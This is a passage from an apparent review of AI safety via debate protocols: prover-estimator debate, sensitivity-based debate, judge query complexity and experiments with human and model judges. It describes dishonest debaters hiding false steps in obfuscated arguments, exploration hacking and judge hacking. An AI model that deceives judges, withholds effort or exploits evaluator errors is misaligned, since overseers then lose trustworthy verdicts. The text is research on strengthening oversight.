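The multiple also rises steeply with the number of subclaims, q, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The ten ranges keep the arithmetic simple, but in practice Alice would have to split each claim into only a few parts.

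### Honest arguments that are too delicate

Now suppose that Alice is honest. She says that a different number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and correctly claims that none contains a factor. Bob lies, again estimating 0% for her main claim and 90% for each subclaim. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. The judge confirms it, and she gains 0.1. Bob's estimate for the main claim was as wrong as it could be, but he lost very little because he spread the error across ten subclaims.

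Bob's lie is a numerical version of the one-sentence objection that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere. To prevent it, the protocol needs arguments whose conclusions don't depend too heavily on small errors in their subclaims. *Prover-Estimator Debate* calls this property stability.

A decomposition is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε. Whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of getting the wrong answer, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of coming out wrong. In symbols, let z be the list of true answers, z′ a list that may contain errors, and D the rule that works out the conclusion. Then:

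if P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P(D(z′) ≠ D(z)) ≤ ρε.

The errors may be linked in any way. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance of error in the conclusion.

An argument from many pieces of evidence can withstand errors much better. Suppose that 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If exactly ten of the 40, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong but the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. It would be 60 if the conclusion needed all 60 studies to be right.

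An earlier preprint instead defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

The developers have to choose ρ before the debate starts. The opening reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. Alice's argument about the ten ranges has one level. If ρ is 2, she would get 0.25 if Bob honestly agreed with her but only 0.1 if he lied, so Bob would do better by lying. If ρ is 10, Bob would lose only 0.01 by being honest, compared with 0.1 by lying.

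A higher ρ therefore protects delicate arguments, but it makes the reward for telling the truth very small. With five levels, the reward is 1/64 when ρ is 2 and 1/1,000,000 when ρ is 10. Training has to detect this small reward in noisy results.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem in *Prover-Estimator Debate* has two parts.

- **Completeness:** Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim in her decomposition on all but a fraction γ of questions, and the decomposition is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then there is an honest way for her to play that earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions.
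- **Soundness:** However Alice plays, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η. His size grows with q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question and η is a margin of error that the developers choose.

If Alice is right about 70% of questions, this Bob can limit her average reward to 70% of the full reward plus the margin η, so she does best by being right more often. Developers could also use her average reward to tell whether training had succeeded.

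Soundness doesn't require stability, because Bob can still beat Alice when she uses an unstable argument full of questions that nobody can answer. Stability matters only for rewarding honest arguments, and Alice needs just one stable way to make her case. If she has none, the protocol rejects her argument even when it is correct and both debaters know it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

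For stable arguments, the protocol can save a great deal of work. If each claim splits into ten and the argument has five levels, Bob would reach a single hidden flaw in about one debate in 100,000 by guessing where to attack. With a ρ of 2, training would need on the order of 32 debates to start getting a useful signal. But if every subclaim is necessary, ρ is 10 and the advantage disappears.

The guarantee applies on average over the questions used in training. Bob's estimates could be badly wrong about a rare kind of question without affecting his average result much, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge will pick the right debater in every debate. *Prover-Estimator Debate* argues that any analysis of this kind probably has to be about averages, but doesn't prove it.

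The result about training is weaker still. Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018 that both debaters would be honest at every Nash equilibrium. The new result is about Stackelberg equilibria, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Alice has to commit first, because the proof constructs Bob for a particular Alice. In practice, developers would update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faced an opponent who had adapted to her.

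At such an equilibrium, Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions. This requires that she can answer her subclaims on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and that she has a stable argument on all but the same fraction. With ten levels, ρ = 2 and ε = 1%, the theorem would guarantee that Alice was right on more than 95% of questions, but each condition could fail on only about one question in 205,000.

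Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, but she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. The RSA example supports her caution. The protocol stops Alice from benefiting when she hides a false step among many true ones, but an honest debater whose only argument has the same structure still can't win.

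*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that different kinds of claim may need different treatment. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but a computer can check them if the debaters write them in a formal language such as Lean. Scientific conclusions often rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, which makes them better suited to prover-estimator debate. Some important arguments may fit neither description, such as the case for a plan with 200 steps that all have to work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* addresses how much of the work of handling such arguments is unavoidable, offering a newer protocol and a lower bound.

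### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for their hypothetical research system. They based it on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time.

Their argument compares debate with an ideal process, M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge every path through them. M is too large to run in practice, but they assume it would nearly always reach the truth. Debate then only has to give the same answers as M while following a single path. Obfuscated arguments are the main way this could fail, because M would expose a hidden flaw that a single path would probably miss.

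The safety case therefore needs a proof that obfuscation is a losing strategy for debaters with limited computation. Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that the new protocol would provide one, but listed this as an open question. The corrected theorem gives them much of what they wanted if training finds a good enough Bob.

They also have to assume stability, meaning that small alterations to M don't change the answer. The assumption is needed because training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so debate can only reproduce a slightly altered version of M. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support this assumption for questions about AI research, and left a blank in the safety case where the evidence should go. If the assumption fails, the protocol gives no answer to unstable questions. That would be safe, but the system would not be much use if it couldn't answer most of its users'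 questions.

AI research may be a hard case, because researchers often choose projects by taste and experience. Buhl and colleagues also worry that training might never produce debaters who can handle the enormous arguments needed to spell out a model's rules of thumb.

Some false arguments might get past M itself. Alice could define a term differently in two subclaims so that each looks correct on its own. If the judge sees only the smallest claims, nobody compares the definitions. Cross-examination could catch this, but prover-estimator debate uses something like it only at the last step, when a copy of Alice with no knowledge of the debate must supply the evidence. Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol will combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

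The theorem also assumes that Bob plays well. A model might avoid trying certain good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. If Bob avoided giving low probabilities in this way when he should have given them, Alice's obfuscated arguments could start winning again. Buhl and colleagues say that developers would need evidence that neither debater was passing up large rewards, and that nobody yet knows how to get that evidence.

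Even if all these assumptions held, the system would still make some mistakes. The safety case allows for this by covering a setting where serious harm would take many bad actions. Developers would keep training the system while they used it and reset its datacentre after each task. They would also hold several debates about each finished research paper, and use the paper only if it passed every one. A guarantee about average performance may be enough in that setting, but not for a system that could cause a disaster with a single wrong answer.

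Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety case this way with current techniques. They wanted evidence on, among other things, whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice as the theory predicts and whether instability is a real problem. Most earlier experiments could not test either question, because they used simple debates about reading passages, with few levels of subclaims.

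## The least that catching a lie can cost

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026 by Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, gives a simpler set of rules than prover-estimator debate. Three of them had corrected the theorem about that earlier protocol, and the other was one of its inventors. Under the new rules, Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He either shows that Alice's argument depends too heavily on small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims at random for her to defend. The paper also calculates how many random picks are needed to catch a lie, and proves that no protocol of the same general kind can catch one with far fewer.

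### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose Alice claims that a modelling assumption in her social science project is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do.

If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers really support her, so she must have lied about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't know which ones, but if he picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she lied about it is at least 17 in 66, or slightly more than one in four. If he picks ten, he has a more than 94% chance of finding at least one lie.

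Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her. Falsely counting one paper is enough to turn a minority of 49 into a majority of 50. If Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the false one, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain.

| Papers Alice says support her | Fewest lies she needs | Chance that one pick finds a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
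| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

The larger the majority Alice falsely claims, the more lies she has to tell, and the sooner Bob finds one. So she would rather claim a narrow majority and tell a single lie. The new rules prevent this by letting Bob object to a majority because it is narrow.

### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a limit for ρ, the measure of sensitivity, and on a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote.

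1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question.
2. She splits it into subclaims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't lead to her main answer under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for her split. If it is over the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice splits that subclaim in turn.
5. After d levels, the judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right, and Bob wins if it was wrong.

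Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers. He doesn't need to know which answers are false, or even whether any are. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, he had to know which half of her argument was wrong, which made him vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Alice's claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of ten ranges has a ρ of 10. If the limit were 4, she would lose before Bob had to choose a range.

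### Measuring sensitivity

If Bob picks an answer at random, using the best possible probabilities, he hits a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, however Alice has hidden her lies. The formal name for ρ is fractional block sensitivity.

A sensitive block is any set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse her conclusion. When she claims 66 of 99 papers, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ, and ρ is the smallest possible total:

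minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where

- no weight is negative, and
- the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

This is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which every quantity to be minimised or limited is a sum. The best solution gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Because the weights can be fractions instead of whole papers, the total is 66/17, or about 3.9, which the paper rounds to 4.

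Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's main answer is false, the subclaims she answered falsely form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would give the true answer. Their weights tᵢ therefore add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose a drug deserves approval if its one safety trial is sound and at least two of its three effectiveness trials are. Alice says that all four are sound. The safety trial is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets a weight of 1. Any two effectiveness trials also form a sensitive block, so each gets a weight of ½. The total is 2.5. Bob should check the safety trial 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, which gives him at least a 40% chance of catching any lie that changes whether the drug deserves approval.

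The same number describes how well Alice can hide. Suppose she chooses at random which block to lie about and wants each individual subclaim to be false as rarely as possible. In a second linear program, she gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B:

maximise the sum of all w_B, where

- no weight is negative, and
- for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

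The two programs always have the same optimal value, ρ. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes one as packing as many blocks as possible into the available space and the other as spreading weight so that it hits every block. At best, Alice can reduce the chance that any given subclaim is false to 1/ρ. *Avoiding Obfuscation* proves that this is the same ρ as in its definition of stability.

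The idea is older than AI debate. According to *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016), Tal and, independently, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan introduced the measure. They were studying how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013) describes a checker who knows what a string of bits is supposed to be, reads each bit with a probability set by such weights, and rejects the string if any bit read differs. Bob does much the same with Alice's answers.

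For a majority vote, Bob's calculation is easy because the papers are interchangeable. An irregular rule with 99 subclaims could have an enormous number of sensitive blocks, which is one reason to keep the rule simple.

### The price of depth

The judge may not be able to tell whether a single paper is sound. Alice then has to split that question into subclaims too, perhaps about the paper's data, methods and calculations, and may have to split those again. If she lied about the main claim, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at the first level, and the same chance at each later level if his previous pick was false. After d levels, Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so catching her once takes at most about ρ^d debates on average.

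Suppose there are three levels, and Alice splits every claim into 99 subclaims.

- With a two-thirds majority at every level, ρ is about 4, and ρ^d is 64.
- With a majority of 50 out of 99 at every level, ρ^d is 125,000.
- An exhaustive search would have to check all 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 of the smallest subclaims.

These are typical numbers of debates, and running that many doesn't guarantee that Alice is caught. If each debate has a one in 64 chance of exposing her, 64 debates would expose her about 63% of the time, and it would take 293 to reach 99%. The number of debates needed also rises quickly with depth. At ten levels, even a ρ of 4 means about a million debates, although an exhaustive search would take about 10^20 checks.

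An honest Alice never loses under these rules if she can answer every subclaim, so a single loss proves that she was wrong. But this is true only if the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 debates about 95% of the time. Developers could instead check whether she lost more than 1% of her debates, but a dishonest Alice might lose only 1.6%, and it would take thousands of debates to tell the two rates apart reliably.

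### What improves on prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. The new guarantee applies to each question individually, so if Alice gives a false answer, even to a very unusual question, her chance of being caught is at least 1/ρ^d. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* doubted that such a worst-case guarantee was possible.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy in the new game, meaning it is the best way to play whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice with a correct answer and a suitable way to split it wins however Bob plays. If her answer is false, Bob wins by following the rules and repeating the debate enough times. In prover-estimator debate, Bob had to adapt his strategy to the particular Alice he faced, which could be very complicated.

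*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that dominant strategies should make training more stable, but reports no experiments. Guan and Hou's tests of prover-estimator debate give some reason to agree. The model in Bob's role never learned to estimate well, and under the new rules a short program could replace it whenever the agreed rule was as simple as a majority vote. Alice would still have to learn to split claims into relevant parts, which the models in those tests didn't learn either.

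The new protocol covers the same class of problems as the old one. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, she can't win with that claim under either protocol.

### Why other rules can't do much better

Li and colleagues prove that even a cleverer Bob couldn't find the one false paper among 50 with fewer picks, if asking the judge is the only way to learn about a paper.

Suppose that all 50 papers are sound, and that some method selects ten to ask about. Whatever the method, at least one paper has at most a 20% chance of being selected. Now suppose that this paper is false and everything else is the same. The method runs exactly as before unless it selects that paper, so at least 80% of the time it gives the same answer as when Alice was telling the truth.

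The general proof repeats this argument at every level of a tree of claims in which every split has a ρ of at least some fixed value. To give the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whether or not Alice is lying, a method has to ask at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d questions, where d is the number of levels. If ρ is 50, there are three levels and the method should be right 90% of the time, the minimum is 100,000 questions. The new protocol needs about 288,000 debates, with one question each, to catch a lie 90% of the time, which is within a factor of three of that minimum.

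The minimum holds even though the proof makes generous assumptions in Bob's favour. He is honest, he works with the judge, he can see the whole tree from the start, and he and the judge can talk to Alice as much as they like. But the minimum applies to a given tree, so Alice may be able to lower it by arguing for the same claim in a different way.

The proof also assumes that human judgement is a black box, so that the judge's answer about one paper gives no information about any other. Real papers are often connected. If 40 of the 50 used the same dataset, Bob could check the dataset once instead of checking 40 papers. The proof rules out the simplest such shortcut by requiring every question at the bottom of the tree to be different.

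*How to Avoid Debate*, which uses no opponent, shows how much difference such connections could make. If a conclusion would survive a fraction ε of wrong answers, a checker needs roughly 1/ε questions because it can only sample the answers. But if the answers all come from a low-degree polynomial, one question is enough, because the polynomial's values constrain each other, just as two points on a straight line determine the rest. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial. Nobody knows how to do this for human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind it. They hope that some weaker assumption about how people judge will be enough.

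They also suggest making better use of Bob. He may be able to solve the same problems as Alice, but in the new protocol he only calculates some weights and makes a random choice. Different rules might let him exploit the limits on what she can work out.

### True claims that lose

Li and colleagues consider it natural to make Alice lose when her argument is too sensitive. They write that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step and would fail if one piece of evidence changed. A judge who is usually right about single papers may still be wrong about one of 50, which is enough to undo a narrow majority. A claim that 66 papers support Alice would still hold after 16 such mistakes.

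*How to Avoid Debate* makes the same case and adds that redundancy can make many tasks more robust. For example, developers could ask several people about each paper and take the majority answer. That would protect Alice from a careless judge, but Bob would find it just as hard to spot a single false paper among 50.

Under this rule, a debater can lose even when her claim is true. With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers out of 99. If exactly 60 papers supported her, she would have a comfortable majority and be telling the truth, but she would lose because ρ would be about 5.5.

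The rule also penalises claims whose evidence is clear. If a candidate wins an election by 50 votes to 49, all 50 votes are necessary, but the result isn't in doubt if the ballots were clear. Long proofs have the same problem, since one false step invalidates the whole proof. With three levels and a limit of 4, an argument in which every step is necessary can have at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 steps.

Alice could try to get a proof of about 1,000 steps past the limit by splitting it in half ten times, with a ρ of only 2 at each split. Catching one false step would then take about 2^10 = 1,024 debates, roughly as many as the proof has steps. The small splits would satisfy the rule without reducing the work of checking the proof.

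Claims that something is absent are sensitive for the same reason. To show that a program has no backdoor, Alice has to vouch for every part of it, and one bad part makes her wrong, whereas she can show that it has a backdoor by pointing to one. The argument that a backdoor exists has a ρ of 1, the lowest possible, because it rests entirely on one subclaim, which Bob can pick every time. Temple made a similar comparison between proving a general claim and giving a counterexample. The sensitivity of claims of absence is awkward for supervising AI systems, because people will often want to know that a piece of work contains nothing harmful.

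Developers could accept more true claims by raising the limit, but this would also help dishonest arguments. If they allowed a ρ of 50 so that Alice could defend narrow majorities, they would have to plan for about 125,000 debates at three levels instead of 64.

### What the judge has to read

The minimum of about ρ^d questions applies to Bob and the judge combined. The judge's share can be very small even when the total is very large, because Bob can predict most of the judge's answers, as in doubly-efficient debate.

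In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little a judge can read and still be sure of picking the right side. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read for this, counting both the question and the debate.

Suppose the question is what a circuit of about a million gates outputs for a given input. Each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes 20 bits, and then three more bits for the gate's two inputs and its output. If Alice has written that an AND gate turned a 1 and a 0 into a 1, she has lied. The judge has read 23 bits out of more than a million. For a circuit of s gates, the total is at most log₂ s + 3.

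A judge can also decide without Alice's long list. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow back from each gate, until they reach one bit of the original question. This debate is much shorter, but the judge has to read every move. It suits circuits in which each path from input to output passes through only a few gates.

The paper's main theorem extends the first method to nearly everything that debate can decide in principle. Alice writes out every step the judge would otherwise take to read the whole debate and work out who won, Bob names one step, and the judge checks it. For a question n bits long, the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n. This method covers the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information supplied in advance for each question length.

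The judge can't read much less than this. If all n bits of the question can affect the answer, any of them might be the one in dispute, and the judge needs at least log₂ n bits to tell them apart. Choosing at random what to read would save at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit question, however complex the problem is. That figure is closer to the minimum than to what the theorem guarantees. If computing the verdict took a circuit of n³ gates, for example, their formula would give 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

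This measure doesn't count the debaters' work or the length of the debate, and it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob's message may be only 20 bits long, but he may have had to recompute a million gates to work out which 20 bits to send. For harder problems in PSPACE, his work could grow exponentially with the length of the question. If he faced an obfuscated argument, he might never find out what to send. It is an open question whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters had limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models would show a similar pattern.

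A bit is also an odd unit for human effort. Checking one gate takes a moment, but a single yes-or-no ruling on whether a study's methods are sound could take an expert all day.

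## Whether human judges side with the honest debater

The theorems about debate assume that the judge rules correctly once the debaters have narrowed their dispute to one small claim. Human judges don't always rule correctly, and several experiments have tested which side they choose. Most of these experiments record only the verdict, so a wrong verdict may mean that the honest debater missed the flaw in the opponent's argument or that the judge didn't recognise it.

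### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In the earliest studies, both published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one turn of debate nor two helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes these as short debates without full access to the relevant information.

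A year later, Michael and colleagues at New York University reported a clear benefit in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. They debated questions about science fiction stories that averaged about 27,700 characters long. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the story, but that every reader got right with unlimited time. Both debaters could read the story. One defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge never saw the story, and in 91% of debates began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

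After each round, the judge updated these probabilities and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Before the deduction for rounds, a judge who finished at 80% for the correct answer lost 0.32 points, and one who finished at 80% for the wrong answer lost 2.32. Each extra round lowered the score by 0.05, so it was worthwhile only if the judge expected to learn something from it.

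Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies, so the higher accuracy didn't come from giving judges more to read. The team added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began. Judges had more practice by then, which probably favoured consultancy. An accuracy of 84% is still below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues aimed for in their physics debates.

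Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching answers, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence. The team expects more skilled debaters to miss fewer important arguments and more skilled consultants to cause more mistakes by withholding evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate was no better than consultancy, possibly because the model was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

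The judge saw the latest speeches only after both debaters had submitted them, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who was lying. Brandolini's law predicts the opposite, but lying was unusually hard here because every false claim had to fit a text that the opponent could quote. Like Frankfurt's liar, the dishonest debater could not simply make things up.

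Khan and colleagues got similar results in 2024 with language models as debaters, again using a text hidden from the judge. Debate made both human judges and weaker model judges more accurate. Accuracy also rose when the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, which suggests that in this setting persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

### What a verified quotation does

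In the New York debates, each speech could include up to 250 characters copied from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so the judge could be sure they were genuine.

Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned her ship, and the dishonest debater says the engines had failed. The honest debater quotes a line from the story: "The engines had never run better." The quotation refutes the claim, and the judge can accept it without knowing about spaceships or trusting the debater. If quotations weren't verified, the dishonest debater could deny that the line exists or invent another saying the engines exploded. The judge would then have to choose between two unsupported claims, and the honest debater would have to use another speech to defend a genuine quotation.

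Verified quotations therefore make it easier to show a flaw and harder to make a spurious objection. The single pixel in the game about cats and dogs and the ferry timetable in the journey to Bali had the same effect.

The short text also makes flaws easier to find. A debater can read a whole story in about 20 minutes and then search it for anything that contradicts the other side. A dishonest debater would therefore struggle to hide one false step among a thousand true ones.

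A quotation can prove that a passage appears in a story, but not what the story implies. The researchers avoided questions that one or two sentences could settle, so the judge usually had to combine several passages. Dishonest debaters could also quote accurately but out of context, and the honest debater then had to use part of a 750-character speech to restore the context. Two full quotations covered only about 1.8% of an average story, so it mattered which passages a debater chose.

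Many questions people might want AI systems to debate have no text that both sides accept. If two systems disagree about whether a research plan will work, a verified quotation can show what the plan proposes, but the judge still has to decide whether it will work.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science fiction debates had no reason to prefer either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied judges who did have one. They recruited people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 and compared how debate and consultancy affected their assessments of 121 claims about the disease. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers, and the researchers selected ones that were hard to assess, first with a language model and then by reviewing them themselves.

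Carro and colleagues built on this design in five experiments with 507 human judges in total. By their comparison, the human judges in Rahman and colleagues' study gained less from debate than their own judges did, but were also more accurate to begin with.

The researchers used ten scientific and technological topics that they expected most people to know little about, with ten questions on each. Each judge first stated a belief on a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half began with the true belief and half with the false one. The judge then chose between two statements on a narrower question, read a debate about it and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words.

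These debaters had no verified text to quote. In one debate, the honest debater argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and cited the passenger jet Concorde. The dishonest debater replied that nobody had yet built a reliable supersonic airliner, so there was nothing to ban. A judge who knew about Concorde could see at once that this was false, but any other judge had only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

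Among judges who simply read a debate and answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Two more groups read the same kind of debate and gave a second answer before going on to discuss it with others, so their second answers test the same thing. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| What the judges saw before their second answer | Judges | Right at first | Right afterwards | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
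|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, with a discussion among people to follow | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, with a discussion with two AI models to follow | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |

The first group's improvement doesn't look like the result of judges simply guessing again, although that could have raised its accuracy because it began below chance. People who guess again should abandon right and wrong answers at about the same rate, but after the debate, 35% of the judges who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had been right. Consultancy fits the guessing pattern much better, with 41% of the judges who had been wrong and 44% of those who had been right changing their answer.

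The first group's 16-point gain probably overstates the effect, because the other two groups gained 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, debate raised accuracy from 48.5% to 58.6%, so people still chose the wrong answer about four times in ten.

Judges' prior beliefs continued to matter after the debate. In the first group, judges who began with the false general belief went from 20% to 44% correct on the narrower question, so most of them still sided with the dishonest debater. Those who began with the true belief went from 62% to 70%.

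In another experiment, judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because it is close to the first group's 57.6%. The comparison is too imprecise to establish this, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

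Consultancy raised the judges' confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate. Confidence was more informative after a debate, when judges who reported 75 or higher were right 74% of the time. A developer could therefore discard all verdicts except the confident ones, but this would remove many verdicts. At a cutoff of 85, fewer than three in ten remained, and 75% of them were right.

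The study is also limited because the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them. The questions called for unfamiliar facts and involved little reasoning, so the debates don't show how judges would cope with a long argument that has a false step in the middle.

### More judges

A developer who can't trust one judge could ask several. Carro and colleagues tested this in their analysis by sorting judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting each group's votes. The judges in a group never met. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

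Voting can help judges only a little if they are barely better than chance. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority does worse, at about 35%. Similarly, in the weighted votes, groups in which most members had started with the true general belief were right 86% of the time, while the other groups were right 44% of the time.

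Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four judges talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Errors that judges share are more dangerous in a debate than in an ordinary survey. Suppose a judge is wrong about 2% of small claims. This does little harm if the debaters reach claims at random. But if the errors follow a pattern, a dishonest debater can learn it and steer each debate towards a claim that the judge will get wrong. Winning through a judge's systematic errors instead of through better evidence is judge exploitation, which researchers often call judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a jury could reduce the risk if its members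 were different enough not to make the same mistakes.

The human votes are only a partial test of that argument. Carro and colleagues assigned both debaters their statements in advance, so the dishonest one couldn't search for a claim that would fool the whole jury.

### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to language models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this drop was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other three large models did not change significantly.

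Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate had little room to help. The researchers therefore instructed models to start from a general belief, which was true half the time. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate mostly reinforced the assigned belief. Accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for copies that started with a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% for those that started with a true one. The instructions asked models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so these results partly reflect how each model balanced the two requests.

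In a further test, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it, with two copies starting from one belief and the third from the opposite one. When only one copy had the right answer, it gave that answer up during the discussion 25.8% of the time, while a copy that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures for minority members were 16.5% and 8.6%. When the panels mixed different models and personas, wrong minorities changed their answers more often than right ones.

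Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but the evidence is weak. When they controlled for how confident the minority and majority were, the difference between right and wrong minorities was not statistically significant. The models may also have held on to false beliefs more firmly for reasons unrelated to the arguments. In addition, the judges were discussing the answer with each other, and being outnumbered counted heavily against the minority whether it was right or wrong. The result better supports counting votes before judges talk to each other, at least when they are all copies of one model.

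### Rhetoric that the opponent couldn't answer

An honest debater may show a flaw clearly and still lose to an opponent who writes more impressively. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much presentation matters, using four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought them guilty. Both models had to stick to the facts of the story.

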